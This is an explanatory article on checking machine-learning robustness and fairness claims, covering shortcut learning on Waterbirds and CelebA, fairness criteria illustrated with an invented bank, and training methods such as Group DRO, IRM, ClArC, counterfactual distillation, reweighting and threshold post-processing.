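# Verifying claimed robustness and fairness of machine learning models with interpretability methods

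## What does it mean to say that a model is robust or fair?

A machine learning model is a program that learns its behaviour from examples instead of following hand-written rules. Developers give it labelled data, such as photographs with the name of the animal in each, and a training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers until its predictions match the labels. They then measure how often it is right on examples left out of training. When a model is used to sort X-rays or job applications, people also want it to be robust and fair. A robust model keeps working when the data change, and a fair model treats groups of people properly, in a sense its developers have to define. Developers usually support either claim with a test score. Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model between input and output, offers a way to check whether the model has the property the score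 is meant to measure.

### Robustness: the Waterbirds example

Much of the research on robustness uses Waterbirds, a set of edited bird photographs. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, made it by cutting birds out of an existing photo collection and pasting them onto backgrounds of water (ocean or lake) or land (bamboo or broadleaf forest). The model has to tell waterbirds, such as gulls, puffins and mallards, from landbirds. In the training set, 95% of the waterbirds appear on water and 95% of the landbirds on land. In the test set, each kind of bird appears equally often on both backgrounds.

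This is a distribution shift, a difference between a model's training data and the data it is later used on. Here the kinds of bird and background stay the same, and only how often they appear together changes. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) points out that randomly splitting one collection into training and test sets produces no shift. Most benchmarks are made this way.

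The background in Waterbirds is a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but not reliably elsewhere. Many papers call this a spurious feature. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, complain that separate research communities study the same problem under different names and seldom cite each other. One of those names, the Clever Hans effect, comes from a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was picking up signals unrelated to the sums. Shortcuts also arise in data where nobody put them deliberately. Cows mostly stand on grass, and Geirhos and colleagues describe image models that recognise cows well in typical scenes but fail when the cow is on a beach.

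We can see how well a model could do with only a shortcut by scoring a rule that ignores the bird and answers "waterbird" for a water background and "landbird" for a land background. *SwordBench* (Zaigrajew, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026) and *ExMap* (2024) both give the number of training images for each combination of bird and background. The test counts below come from *SwordBench*.

| Group | Training images | Test images | Accuracy of the background rule |
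|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 2,255 | 100% |
| Landbirds on water | 184 | 2,255 | 0% |
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 642 | 0% |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 642 | 100% |
| All images | 4,795 | 5,794 | 95% in training, 50% on the test set |

The rule classifies 4,555 (3,498 + 1,057) of the 4,795 training images correctly, or 95%, and gets the other 240 wrong. On the test set, where the background no longer predicts the type of bird, it does no better than chance.

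Each of the four rows is a group, a subset of the data defined by an attribute (here the background), often in combination with the label. Worst-group accuracy is the model's accuracy on the group where it does worst, which is 0% for the background rule. When Sagawa and colleagues trained a standard image network on Waterbirds in the ordinary way, it reached 97.3% accuracy on average and 60.0% on its worst group. This average weights each test group by its share of the training set, and the background rule would score 95% on the same measure. A high average can therefore mislead, since the trained network scores only 2.3 points above a rule that ignores the bird.

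Worst-group accuracy is worth reporting because it is the lowest accuracy a model can have under any mix of the groups. Suppose the model has accuracies a₁ to a₄ on the four groups, and later data contain the groups in shares q₁ to q₄, which sum to 1. Its accuracy on those data is q₁a₁ + q₂a₂ + q₃a₃ + q₄a₄. This weighted average cannot be lower than the smallest of the four accuracies, and it equals that accuracy when all the data come from the worst group.

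However, the floor holds only for changes in the proportions of the four groups. It doesn't cover a gull in a car park or a photograph from a dirty lens, because those images belong to none of the groups. "Robust" therefore means little until someone names the shift. Whether a model is robust also depends on what it is for. Geirhos and colleagues note that the intended solution depends on the observer, and a person who wanted to sort these photographs by habitat would regard the bird as the shortcut.

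### Fairness: three criteria and one set of borrowers

A protected attribute is a personal characteristic, such as race or sex, that should not improperly affect a decision. Most of the disagreement is about what counts as improper. Researchers have expressed this as several statistical criteria, three of which are very common. In the notation below, A is the person's group, Y is the true outcome (1 if a borrower repays) and Ŷ is the decision (1 if the bank lends).

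- Demographic parity: every group receives positive decisions at the same rate. Formally, P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a) is the same for every group a.
- Equalised odds: every group has the same true positive rate and the same false positive rate. Formally, P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a, Y = y) is the same for every group a, both for y = 1 and for y = 0. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, introduced this criterion.
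- Calibration by group: a given risk score means the same actual risk in every group. If a model gives some people an 80% chance of repaying, about 80% of them should repay, and this should hold within each group separately.

An invented example shows how a model can satisfy one of the criteria and violate another. A bank has 100 applicants from group A, of whom 50 would repay a loan, and 100 from group B, of whom 20 would repay. The bank tests three models for approving loans on these 200 people.

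| Model | Group | Repayers approved | Defaulters approved | Approval rate | Repay among approved | Repay among refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity model | A | 40 of 50 (80%) | 0 of 50 (0%) | 40% | 100% | 17% |
| Parity model | B | 20 of 20 (100%) | 20 of 80 (25%) | 40% | 50% | 0% |
| Odds model | A | 40 of 50 (80%) | 10 of 50 (20%) | 50% | 80% | 20% |
| Odds model | B | 16 of 20 (80%) | 16 of 80 (20%) | 32% | 50% | 6% |
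| Calibrated model | A | 48 of 50 (96%) | 12 of 50 (24%) | 60% | 80% | 5% |
| Calibrated model | B | 16 of 20 (80%) | 4 of 80 (5%) | 20% | 80% | 5% |

Each model satisfies the criterion in its name and fails the other two. The odds model approves 80% of repayers and 20% of defaulters in both groups, but it approves 50% of all applicants in group A and only 32% in group B. Among the applicants it approves, 80% in A repay, compared with 50% in B. The calibrated model assigns an 80% chance of repaying to everyone it approves and a 5% chance to everyone it refuses, and both scores are correct in both groups. However, it approves 96% of repayers in A and only 80% in B, and 24% of defaulters in A compared with 5% in B.

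The parity model illustrates Hardt and colleagues' objection to demographic parity. To bring both approval rates to 40%, it rejects 10 people in group A who would have repaid and approves 20 in group B who default. A model that predicted every repayment correctly would approve 50% of A and 20% of B, which satisfies equalised odds but fails demographic parity. Hardt and colleagues add that a bank could meet demographic parity by choosing borrowers carefully in one group and carelessly in the other, provided the approval rates match.

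The choice of fairness criterion has mattered in practice. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) discusses COMPAS, a tool that estimates the chance that a defendant will be arrested again. Its critics found that it wrongly labelled Black defendants as high risk more often than white defendants. Later analyses found that its scores were equally well calibrated for both groups. Both findings can be true because the criteria can conflict.

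### Why the two claims belong together

A protected attribute can itself be a shortcut. Sagawa and colleagues repeated their experiment on CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits, with hair colour as the label and sex in place of the background. Only 1,387 of the 162,770 training images show blond men, so sex helps to predict hair colour. Ordinary training gave 94.8% accuracy on average and 41.1% on the worst group. Hiring data can have the same structure. Geirhos and colleagues cite a tool that Amazon developed to pick strong candidates from their résumés. It had learned from past human decisions, and it preferred men. Removing applicants' names did not help, because the model could infer sex from other details, such as the name of an all-women college. Hardt and colleagues call such details redundant encodings. Because of them, withholding the protected attribute from a model is not enough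 to make it fair.

Geirhos and colleagues link some, but not all, problems of unfair decision-making to shortcuts. An attribute that reliably predicts an outcome everywhere is not a shortcut, but it could still be wrong to base a decision on it.

More fundamentally, both claims concern what a decision depends on, which outcome statistics do not determine. Hardt and colleagues constructed two cases to prove this. In the first, the best available score adds the applicant's group, coded as +1 or −1, to a feature such as financial activity. In the second, the score is only the applicant's wealth, which differs between the groups and directly determines the chance of repaying. They chose the probabilities so that group, outcome and score have identical joint distributions in both cases. Any test that uses only those three quantities, as all three criteria above do, must therefore give the same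 result for both scores, even though only the first score profiles people by group.

### A good score, encoding and use

Developers who call a model robust or fair may therefore mean one of three things, and it is easy to run them together:

- The score is good on this test.
- The model does not encode the attribute.
- The model does not use the attribute.

Activations are the numbers a network computes internally while it processes an input. The backbone is the set of layers that turn an input into activations, and the head is the final layer that turns those activations into a prediction. A model encodes an attribute if someone can predict the attribute from the model's activations better than by chance. It uses an attribute if changing only the representation of that attribute, in the input or the activations, changes the output.

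When a model classifies a photograph of a gull on a lake, its backbone may well compute features that distinguish lakes from forests, in which case the model encodes the background. But the model doesn't use the background if the head gives those features no weight, so that replacing the lake with a forest leaves the answer as "waterbird".

A model can encode a person's group without using it, even if nothing in its architecture causes this. Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Is Invariance All You Need for Algorithmic Fairness?* that activations may hold only task-relevant features and still reveal a person's group, because those features are more common in one group. Suppose that, for the invented borrowers, a model's activations contained only the correct answer, repay or default. Guessing "group A" for every repayer and "group B" for every defaulter would be right for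 50 + 80 = 130 of the 200 people. The model therefore encodes the group, since 65% of the guesses are right, against 50% by chance. Parikh and colleagues also stress that the result depends on the data, because the same model might reveal nothing when tested on groups with equal repayment rates.

A model that ignores a protected attribute can still fail a fairness criterion, and a model that meets the criterion may do so by using the attribute. The wealth score of Hardt and colleagues does not use the applicant's group, and it fails equalised odds. They correct it by subtracting a term for the group, so the corrected score satisfies equalised odds but uses the protected attribute. Whether that is a remedy or a new wrong is a moral and legal question, but anyone who wants to argue about it has to know which of the two scores they are judging.

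Three families of methods help to find out. Feature attribution gives each input feature, such as a pixel or a word, a score for its contribution to one prediction. For images, researchers usually display the scores as a heatmap. The scores are indirect evidence of what the model uses. High scores on the lake and low scores on the gull, for example, suggest that the decision rests on the background.

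A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict an attribute from a model's activations. It can show only whether the activations encode the attribute. For example, a probe might recover an image's background from the activations even if the model's head doesn't use it.

An intervention is a deliberate change to an input or to a model's activations to see whether the output changes. For example, Zaigrajew and colleagues remove the component of an image model's activations along a direction that represents the background. Interventions give the most direct evidence of whether a model uses a feature, because use is defined by what happens to the output under such a change.

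## How are models trained to hold up when the data change?

Ordinary training produced the Waterbirds network that did well on average but badly on its worst group. Most methods for making such a network robust keep its architecture and change what training minimises, which examples it uses or which layers it updates. These methods differ a good deal in the labels they require.

### Average loss and invariant risk minimisation

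A training procedure adjusts a model's parameters θ to lower its loss, a number that measures how wrong each prediction is. Ordinary training, or empirical risk minimisation (ERM), lowers the average loss ℓ over all n training examples, each an input xᵢ with a label yᵢ:

minimise over θ: (1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(θ; xᵢ, yᵢ)

ERM needs no labels beyond the yᵢ. But on Waterbirds, the bird and background are mismatched in only 5% of the training images that ERM averages over, and a large network can memorise those images. The network that Sagawa and colleagues trained classified every group of training images perfectly, so its training loss did not reveal that it would misclassify 40% of its worst group on the test set.

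*Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019) introduced a method of the same name (IRM), which needs data from several environments, meaning sets collected under different conditions, such as at different hospitals. It looks for a backbone Φ on top of which a single head w is the best possible head in every environment at once. With Rₑ for the average loss in environment e, the problem is:

minimise over Φ and w: Σₑ Rₑ(w∘Φ), where w must minimise Rₑ for that Φ in every environment e

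Suppose 95% of the birds in one set of photographs appear on their usual background, and 70% in another. A head that uses the background should make more confident predictions in the first set than in the second, so no single head is best for both. A single head can be best for both if it uses features of the bird itself, so the constraint favours those features. If the figure were 95% in both sets, the background would also satisfy the constraint.

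Enforcing the constraint exactly means solving a second optimisation problem inside the first. *Continual Invariant Risk Minimization* (2023) describes the usual approximation, IRMv1, which fixes the head and requires only that it be approximately and locally optimal. IRMv1 multiplies the model's output by a constant w = 1 and adds a penalty, λ(dRₑ/dw)², for each environment. When the derivative is zero, a small change to w would not lower the loss in that environment. According to *Meta-Learned Invariant Risk Minimization* (2021), IRMv1's guarantee requires more environments than shortcuts, and even then the method can fail if each environment has too little data.

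### Group DRO

Group distributionally robust optimisation (Group DRO) replaces the average with the largest group loss:

minimise over θ: max over g of (average loss in group g)

It needs a group label for every training image. Sagawa and colleagues gave each group a weight q_g, with the weights summing to 1, and repeated three steps:

1. Draw an example from one of the groups and compute its loss.
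2. Multiply that group's weight by exp(η × loss), where η is a step size, and rescale all the weights so that they sum to 1 again.
3. Adjust the model's parameters to lower the loss on the example, by an amount proportional to the group's weight.

For example, two groups might each start with a weight of 0.5, with the step size set to 1. If an example from the first group has a loss of 0.1 and one from the second has a loss of 1.1, the weights become 0.27 and 0.73, which gives the second group almost three times as much influence on training as the first.

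Group DRO stops helping when the network can memorise the training data, because the largest group loss is then near zero and there is nothing left to correct. On CelebA, Group DRO with standard settings did no better on the worst group than ERM. Sagawa and colleagues fixed this with a much stronger penalty on large parameters, which stops a network from fitting every training image. Under that penalty, worst-group accuracy with ERM was 21.3% on Waterbirds and 37.8% on CelebA, while Group DRO reached 84.6% and 86.7%.

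Small groups also lose more accuracy between training and testing, so Sagawa and colleagues added C/√n_g to the loss of each group, where n_g is the number of examples in the group. At C = 2, the setting that did best on Waterbirds, this adds 0.27 to the loss for the 56 waterbirds on land and 0.03 for the 3,498 landbirds on land. Worst-group accuracy rose to 90.5%, and average accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.7%.

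A simpler alternative is to sample every group equally often. In a wider search over settings, this scored 88.0% on the worst Waterbirds group, against 91.4% for Group DRO. On MultiNLI, a set of sentence pairs in which words like "never" are a shortcut for spotting contradictions, it scored 64.8%, below both ERM (66.4%) and Group DRO (77.7%). Equal sampling fixes each group's weight in advance, whereas Group DRO shifts weight during training towards whichever group is still hard to fit.

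### Methods that need fewer group labels

Just Train Twice (JTT), from 2021, first trains a model for a short time, then trains a second model with more weight on the training examples the first one got wrong. The first model tends to pick up shortcuts early, so its errors should fall mostly on examples that contradict them.

JTT needs no group labels for the training data, but it depends on stopping the first model's training at the right moment, because a fully trained network makes hardly any training errors. Kumar (2026) points out in *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* that developers usually choose that moment using validation data with group labels. Validation data are examples set aside for choosing between versions of a model.

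Deep feature reweighting (DFR) takes an ordinary ERM model, freezes the backbone and retrains only the head, on a set with equally many examples from each group. It assumes that the backbone already encodes the bird's features and that the head gives the background too much weight. DFR leaves the background encoded, but the retraining is meant to stop the model from using it. It cannot help if the backbone never learned the bird's features. The smallest group also limits the size of the balanced set. If there are four groups and the smallest has eight images, the set can contain at most 32 images.

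*Improving Group Robustness on Spurious Correlation via Evidential Alignment* (Ye, Zheng and Zhang, 2025) lists worst-group accuracies on Waterbirds of 72.6% for ERM, 86.7% for JTT and 92.9% for DFR. On CelebA, the same methods score 47.2%, 81.1% and 88.3%. The paper's own method, which uses no group labels, estimates how uncertain the model is about each example, weights the misclassified ones by that uncertainty and retrains the head. It reached 92.2% on Waterbirds and 84.4% on CelebA. ERM's Waterbirds score is 12.6 points higher here than in Sagawa and colleagues' first experiment, so comparing methods within a study is safer than comparing them across studies.

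Raising accuracy on the worst group can lower average accuracy. On CheXpert, a set of chest X-rays that Ye and colleagues grouped by race and sex, ERM's accuracy was 22.0% on the worst group and 90.8% on average. DFR raised worst-group accuracy to 72.7% but lowered the average to 78.7%. JTT and the method Ye and colleagues proposed also lowered average accuracy by more than ten points each.

### Building an explanation into training

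Another family of methods uses information about what the model relies on. The oldest of them, *right for the right reasons*, dates from 2017 and needs a mask m for each image, equal to 1 on irrelevant pixels and 0 on relevant ones. It adds a penalty to the usual loss:

loss = ℓ(θ; x, y) + λ‖m ⊙ ∇ₓf(x)‖²

The gradient ∇ₓf(x) measures how much the output changes when each pixel changes slightly, and multiplying by the mask (⊙) keeps only the gradient's values at the irrelevant pixels. The penalty is therefore small when slight changes to those pixels barely affect the output.

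However, a gradient describes the model only at one exact image. Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla (2025) argue in *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution* that the gradient is a poor training target because, in a deep network, an imperceptible change to the masked region can alter it drastically. Their variant, R4, penalises the largest gradient within a small range of changes to the masked region. Computing that maximum exactly is intractable, so they approximate it in three ways.

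On Decoy MNIST, a set of handwritten digits with a planted shortcut, worst-group accuracy was 22.4% for ERM, 85.4% for the original penalty and 94.7% for the best version of R4. On ISIC, a set of skin lesion photographs, ERM scored 51.7% and the original penalty 63.0%, while the three versions of R4 ranged from 66.7% to 78.2%.

A mask is no use against a shortcut that covers the whole image, such as its brightness. The Class Artifact Compensation (ClArC) methods deal with such cases by working on the activations. They need a label for whether each of a sample of images contains the shortcut, from which they estimate a direction v in the activations that represents it (a concept activation vector). Three versions use v differently:

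- P-ClArC replaces each image's component along v with the average for images without the shortcut. If v = (0, 1), an image's activations are (3, 5) and the average without the shortcut is (2, 1), the corrected activations are (3, 1).
- A-ClArC gives every image the component typical of images *with* the shortcut, then retrains the later layers, which can no longer tell the classes apart by it.
- RR-ClArC retrains the later layers with a penalty, (v · ∇ₐf)², on how much the output changes when the activations a move along v.

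P-ClArC removes the shortcut's direction from what the later layers receive, while RR-ClArC leaves it in place and discourages the model from using it. Both depend on having the right direction v. If v overlaps with a feature the model needs, suppressing v damages that feature too. In *From Hope to Safety*, Dreyer, Pahde and colleagues (2024) planted shortcuts in images and measured how the activations changed. In one network, the directions from standard linear classifiers had a cosine similarity of less than 0.6 with the true average change, compared with more than 0.9 for those from a correlation-based method.

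Counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD) creates the missing examples. An image generator alters each training image just enough to change the model's prediction. A teacher, in practice a human expert, then says whether the true class has changed. For example, the generator might turn the forest behind a landbird into a lake, causing the model to classify the bird as a waterbird. The teacher still sees a landbird, so the image is added to the training set as a landbird on water, one of the rare groups.

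CFKD needs no group labels and can work even if a rare group is empty. But it needs a reliable teacher and a good image generator, and it takes much more computation than the other methods.

### A comparison with scarce data and strong shortcuts

Earlier benchmark studies often gave mixed results, and some found that ERM matched the specialised methods. In their 2026 study, Delzer and Bender compared five methods under conditions meant to resemble medicine, where data are scarce and rare groups tiny. They used five sets of images:

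- Squares: the label is the brightness of a small square, and the shortcut is the brightness of the background.
- Smiling: CelebA portraits, with the opacity of an added watermark as the shortcut for smiling.
- Blond: CelebA portraits, with sex as the shortcut for blond hair.
- Camelyon17: tissue slides with or without breast cancer metastases, with each hospital's colour cast as the shortcut.
- Follicles: ovarian follicles at two stages of growth, with size as a naturally occurring shortcut.

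For every dataset except Follicles, they kept 800 training and 200 validation images and made two versions. In the symmetric version, 98% of each class has its usual shortcut value, leaving two rare groups with eight training and two validation images each. In the asymmetric version, the shortcut is uninformative within one class and 98% consistent in the other, leaving one rare group of the same size. The test sets are larger and contain many more images from the rare groups.

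Delzer and Bender trained a biased network on each dataset with ERM. The network trained on symmetric Camelyon17 classified 99.0% of the validation images correctly, but on the test set its accuracy averaged 55.3% across the four groups and was 9.2% in the worst group. They then applied every method to these biased networks. The table gives the average group accuracy on the test set, with worst-group accuracy in brackets. For these results, the methods that need group labels used the true ones.

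| Dataset | Uncorrected | DFR | Group DRO | P-ClArC | RR-ClArC | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 51.1 (1.8) | 52.1 (4.8) | 61.3 (50.3) | 78.6 (37.3) | 79.6 (53.6) | 94.5 (88.3) |
| Squares, asymmetric | 68.1 (12.0) | 73.9 (50.0) | 77.1 (58.8) | 85.2 (63.0) | 92.4 (81.0) | 91.5 (78.0) |
| Smiling, symmetric | 51.3 (7.3) | 57.5 (34.1) | 56.3 (4.8) | 65.9 (27.6) | 68.7 (32.6) | 79.6 (51.2) |
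| Smiling, asymmetric | 59.4 (1.0) | 58.2 (1.5) | 64.0 (42.7) | 65.6 (14.3) | 80.5 (65.4) | 86.6 (84.4) |
| Blond, symmetric | 72.7 (38.2) | 73.1 (35.8) | 73.0 (39.4) | 74.4 (38.8) | 74.5 (55.8) | 79.1 (52.1) |
| Blond, asymmetric | 76.2 (40.6) | 76.9 (41.8) | 77.2 (43.0) | 77.1 (55.8) | 78.6 (66.1) | 87.2 (67.9) |
| Camelyon17, symmetric | 55.3 (9.2) | 63.2 (23.0) | 72.6 (53.9) | 72.1 (62.6) | 81.3 (68.7) | 78.7 (45.9) |
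| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 75.4 (42.1) | 81.8 (60.5) | 81.0 (75.6) | 81.5 (65.3) | 75.1 (54.9) | 75.4 (36.2) |
| Follicles | 72.5 (48.1) | 82.7 (70.8) | 79.2 (66.7) | 76.6 (66.7) | 79.8 (66.7) | 83.9 (66.7) |
| Mean of the nine | 64.7 (22.3) | 68.8 (35.8) | 71.3 (48.4) | 75.2 (47.9) | 78.9 (60.5) | 84.1 (63.4) |

CFKD had the highest average group accuracy on six of the nine datasets. It brought no improvement on asymmetric Camelyon17, and Delzer and Bender could not determine why because judging altered tissue images requires an expert. The explanation-based methods generally did better than DFR and Group DRO, although P-ClArC and Group DRO had the same mean worst-group accuracy.

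Some of these differences come from the set-up. The CFKD teacher, a stand-in for a human expert, was a model that Delzer and Bender had trained on data with equal groups, so CFKD had information about the rare groups that the other methods lacked. Both had also co-written earlier papers on CFKD. DFR had to take its balanced set from the original training data because there were no images to spare. In most cases the biased network already classified all 32 images in that set correctly, so the loss was almost zero and DFR had little to learn from. On Follicles, where the balanced set had 372 images and the network classified 81.6% of them correctly beforehand, DFR came second.

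Group labels are rarely available in practice, so Delzer and Bender repeated the comparison with labels from SpRAy, a tool that clusters a model's heatmaps. SpRAy gave usable labels for only five of the nine sets, and even for those they mostly had to draw the clusters by hand. On symmetric Smiling, only 20% of the 30 images that SpRAy assigned to one of the rare groups belonged there.

Across those five sets, replacing the true labels with SpRAy's lowered mean average group accuracy by 0.8 points for Group DRO and by 3.2 to 3.9 points for the other three methods that use group labels. Some individual results changed much more. RR-ClArC fell from 79.8% to 68.8% on Follicles, which is worse than no correction. On symmetric Squares it rose from 79.6% to 86.8%. SpRAy's labels there were almost identical to the true ones, so the rise suggests that chance played a part in how the final model was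 chosen.

### Why two validation images are not enough

Each method has settings, such as the layer at which P-ClArC operates, and developers choose them by comparing scores on the validation set. With two validation images in a rare group, accuracy on that group can only be 0%, 50% or 100%. Getting one of those images right instead of wrong raises the average of the four group accuracies by 12.5 points, more than most of the differences between methods in the table.

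A symmetric validation set with only four rare-group images can easily mislead developers about how well a model handles rare groups. A model that is right on half of all rare-group images has a 6% chance (0.5⁴) of getting all four right. If developers try 100 settings that all produce models this poor, about six will look perfect on the rare groups. A model that is right on 90% of rare-group images has a 34% chance (1 − 0.9⁴) of getting at least one of the four wrong.

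Delzer and Bender saw this on asymmetric Blond, where P-ClArC had its best validation score at the first layer they tried inside the network and its best test score at the sixth. RR-ClArC was affected most, because it has many settings and small changes to them had large effects. Group DRO, with only one setting to tune, gave steadier results. A developer with so little data may therefore do better with a method that has fewer settings to tune, even if its best possible result is lower.

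### Finding the affected examples without group labels

Kumar's method is meant to work without group labels, even for validation. It starts from a fully trained ERM model, blurs every training image and records whether the predicted class changes. The reasoning is that the model classifies most images by a shared rule, such as one based on the background, that still works after blurring. The model has to memorise the images that break the rule, and blurring is more likely to change its predictions for those.

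On Waterbirds, blurring changed the prediction for about 70% of the images in each of the two rare groups, against 7.3% of landbirds on land and 3.5% of waterbirds on water. Kumar then split each class by whether the prediction changed and retrained the model, sampling equally from the four resulting sets. Worst-group accuracy rose from 57.3% to 80.8%, compared with 85.8% for the same procedure with true group labels.

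Only 169 of the 462 images that the method flagged came from the rare groups. The false alarms did little harm, since their main effect is that the model sees some ordinary images more often. The evidence is thin because it comes from one dataset, one training run and one strength of blur. Blurring also destroys fine detail but preserves a coarse background, which suits Waterbirds, where the shortcut is the background. The results might be quite different for a shortcut that consists of fine detail, such as a small hospital marker.

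### When a shortcut can be removed at all

Better methods cannot always make up for uninformative data. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) analyzes this problem for data from several environments, using a quantity γ that measures how much the shortcut features differ between environments when the intended features are held fixed. In their main model, if the shortcut relates to the label in the same way in every environment, γ is zero and no amount of data can separate the shortcut from the intended features. The two photograph collections that both have 95% of birds on their usual background are an example.

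If the environments do differ, the number of examples needed from each one is proportional to:

k(d − k) / (|E|γ²)

Here d is the total number of feature dimensions, k is the number that belong to the intended features, and |E| is the number of environments. Doubling the number of environments halves the requirement, while doubling γ cuts it to a quarter. A few very different hospitals can therefore help more than many similar ones. The formula assumes linear relationships, Gaussian noise, and environments that differ along every shortcut direction.

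An algorithm may fail to find the intended feature even when there are enough data to identify it. Zhou and colleagues constructed cases in which an exhaustive search finds the feature from a moderate number of examples, but no efficient algorithm can if an unproved assumption about a related search problem is true. These are worst cases, and they also list conditions under which efficient methods succeed, for example when the shortcut's correlation with the label visibly varies between environments.

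Their experiments on Waterbirds used two versions of the data, one in which the environments shared a strong shortcut and one in which they did not. Without the shared shortcut, worst-group accuracy rose from 68% to 84% for ERM, from 74% to 86% for IRM and from 79% to 87% for Group DRO. Changing the data therefore improved ERM by 16 points, while switching from ERM to Group DRO on the original data gained 11. Part of the improvement from changing the data must come from the weaker shortcut, since the change removed the shared bias as well as making the environments more informative.

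## How are models trained to treat groups fairly?

Group DRO and similar methods are designed to raise accuracy on the group where the model is least accurate. Fairness methods are designed to close a gap between groups, such as a difference in approval rates. A model can have such a gap even if it is accurate in every group. Developers can change the data before training, the objective during training, or, after training, the thresholds that turn scores into decisions.

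The invented bank can illustrate all three. A group's base rate is the share of its members with the positive outcome. At the bank, the base rate is 50% in group A, where 50 of 100 applicants would repay, and 20% in group B, where 20 of 100 would.

### Changing the data

Reweighting makes some training examples count more than others. In the standard version, which Kamiran and Calders published in 2012, every example from group a with outcome y gets the weight:

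w(a, y) = P(a) × P(y) / P(a, y)

The numerator is the share of the data this combination would make up if group and outcome were unrelated, and the denominator is its actual share. For example, repayers in group B make up 10% of the applicants. If repayment were unrelated to group, they would make up 50% × 35% = 17.5%, so each of them gets a weight of 17.5% / 10% = 1.75.

| Group and outcome | Applicants | Weight | Weighted count |
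|---|---|---|---|
| A, repays | 50 | 0.70 | 35 |
| A, defaults | 50 | 1.30 | 65 |
| B, repays | 20 | 1.75 | 35 |
| B, defaults | 80 | 0.81 | 65 |

After weighting, 35% of each group repays, so knowing only a person's group no longer helps to predict repayment. Training on the weighted data pushes a model towards demographic parity but doesn't guarantee it, because the groups may still differ in other features that the model uses.

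*Where to Intervene?* (Angelozzi and Arcolezi, 2026) compared eight fairness methods on four datasets, focusing on artificial records generated to protect people's privacy. Reweighting was the most dependable of the three methods that change the data. It narrowed gaps in positive decisions more than gaps in true positive rates, and it reduced accuracy somewhat.

### Changing the objective

A fairness penalty adds a measure of unfairness to the loss:

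minimise over θ: average loss + λ × unfairness

The unfairness term could be the squared difference between the two groups' average scores. If the averages are 0.5 and 0.2, the term is 0.09. Narrowing the difference to 0.1 would reduce the term to 0.01, so with λ = 1, the change lowers the training objective if it adds less than 0.08 to the average loss.

A fairness penalty can reduce the difference it targets without reducing other measures of unfairness. Parikh and colleagues retrained the head of a network on Dutch census data with a penalty on the difference between men's and women's average scores, computed separately for each true outcome. With a penalty weight of λ = 100, the penalty eliminated those differences. But the equalised-odds gap, which measures how far the groups' true and false positive rates differ, was 0.08, compared with 0.06 without the penalty. This can happen because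 two groups with the same average score can still have different shares of people above the decision threshold.

Other penalties measure any kind of statistical dependence. *FAIRSPLIT* (Shkabrii, Beer and colleagues, 2026) divides a network's activations into a part that the head receives and a part that it doesn't. Its penalty discourages dependence on the group in the first part and encourages it in the second, so that the second part can hold the information about the group instead. The network also learns during training which activations belong in which part. An activation goes to the head if it varies less among people with the same outcome than among people in the same group.

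An adversary is a second network that tries to predict the protected attribute from the model's activations. Training alternates between two steps:

1. Adjust the adversary to lower its own loss, L_adv.
2. Adjust the model to lower L_task − λL_adv, where L_task is the model's loss on its real task.

Suppose λ is 0.5, the task loss is 0.40 and the adversary's loss is 0.30, so the model's objective is 0.40 − 0.5 × 0.30 = 0.25. A change to the activations might raise the task loss to 0.45 but reduce the adversary to random guessing, which for two equally large groups means a loss of about 0.69. The objective falls to about 0.10, so training favours the change. However, this shows only that this adversary can no longer identify the group, and a different classifier might still be able to.

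### Changing the thresholds

Hardt and colleagues' method, usually called post-processing, leaves the trained model unchanged and chooses a separate decision threshold for each group, for example to satisfy equalised odds.

Suppose one threshold in group B approves 16 of the 20 repayers (80%) and 16 of the 80 defaulters (20%). No threshold in group A gives exactly those rates. A strict one approves 35 of the 50 repayers and 5 of the 50 defaulters, while a lenient one approves 45 and 15. The bank can approve everyone in A above the strict threshold and toss a coin for those between the two thresholds. On average it then approves 40 repayers (80%) and 10 defaulters (20%), which matches the rates in group B.

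The method works with any model that produces scores, but the bank must know every applicant's group when it decides. Two applicants in group A with the same score can also get different decisions.

Requiring exact equality can also force a group away from its most accurate threshold. In *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, Cruz and Hardt (2023) therefore allow the rates to differ by up to a chosen amount r and find the most accurate thresholds within that limit. In one example, r = 0.05 is enough to make random decisions unnecessary.

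### Which approach works best?

*Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) repeats the common view that methods which change the objective typically give the best trade-off between accuracy and fairness. Cruz and Hardt contradict this view with their experiments. They argue that earlier comparisons were unfair to post-processing because the competing methods often started from different models, and because researchers usually held post-processing to exact equality while allowing the other methods a small gap.

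To compare all the models on equal terms, Cruz and Hardt set each model's group thresholds to maximise accuracy without regard to fairness, even for models trained to be fair. They call this unprocessing, and it shows how good a model's underlying scores are. They then took the most accurate model and post-processed it for every permitted gap r.

They did this for five prediction tasks based on US census data, such as predicting income or health insurance coverage, with race as the protected attribute. For each task they trained 1,000 models, using 50 settings for each of 20 combinations of learning algorithm and fairness method. They trained 11,000 models in total, including those for additional experiments. In every case, post-processing the most accurate model matched or beat all the others at every level of fairness, within the margin of error.

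Fairness training helped on three of the five tasks, where a fairness method produced the most accurate model. But it helped by producing better scores, and post-processing, which adjusts a finished model's decisions, could then achieve any trade-off the other methods offered. Angelozzi and Arcolezi also found that post-processing methods tended to offer the best trade-offs.

Both studies used only tabular data, and Cruz and Hardt tested only equalised odds. Hardt and colleagues had already proved that post-processing is close to optimal when a model's scores are close to the best possible predictions. Common algorithms probably produce such scores on census tables, but the result may not carry over to images or text.

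Post-processing can also widen gaps between groups in practice. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (Narla, 2026) applied a widely used tool for setting group thresholds to models from eight evaluations, including lending, criminal justice and education. The tool narrowed the demographic parity gap for 9 of the 14 models that started with a gap above 0.2. It slightly widened the gap for 3 of the 4 models that started below 0.05.

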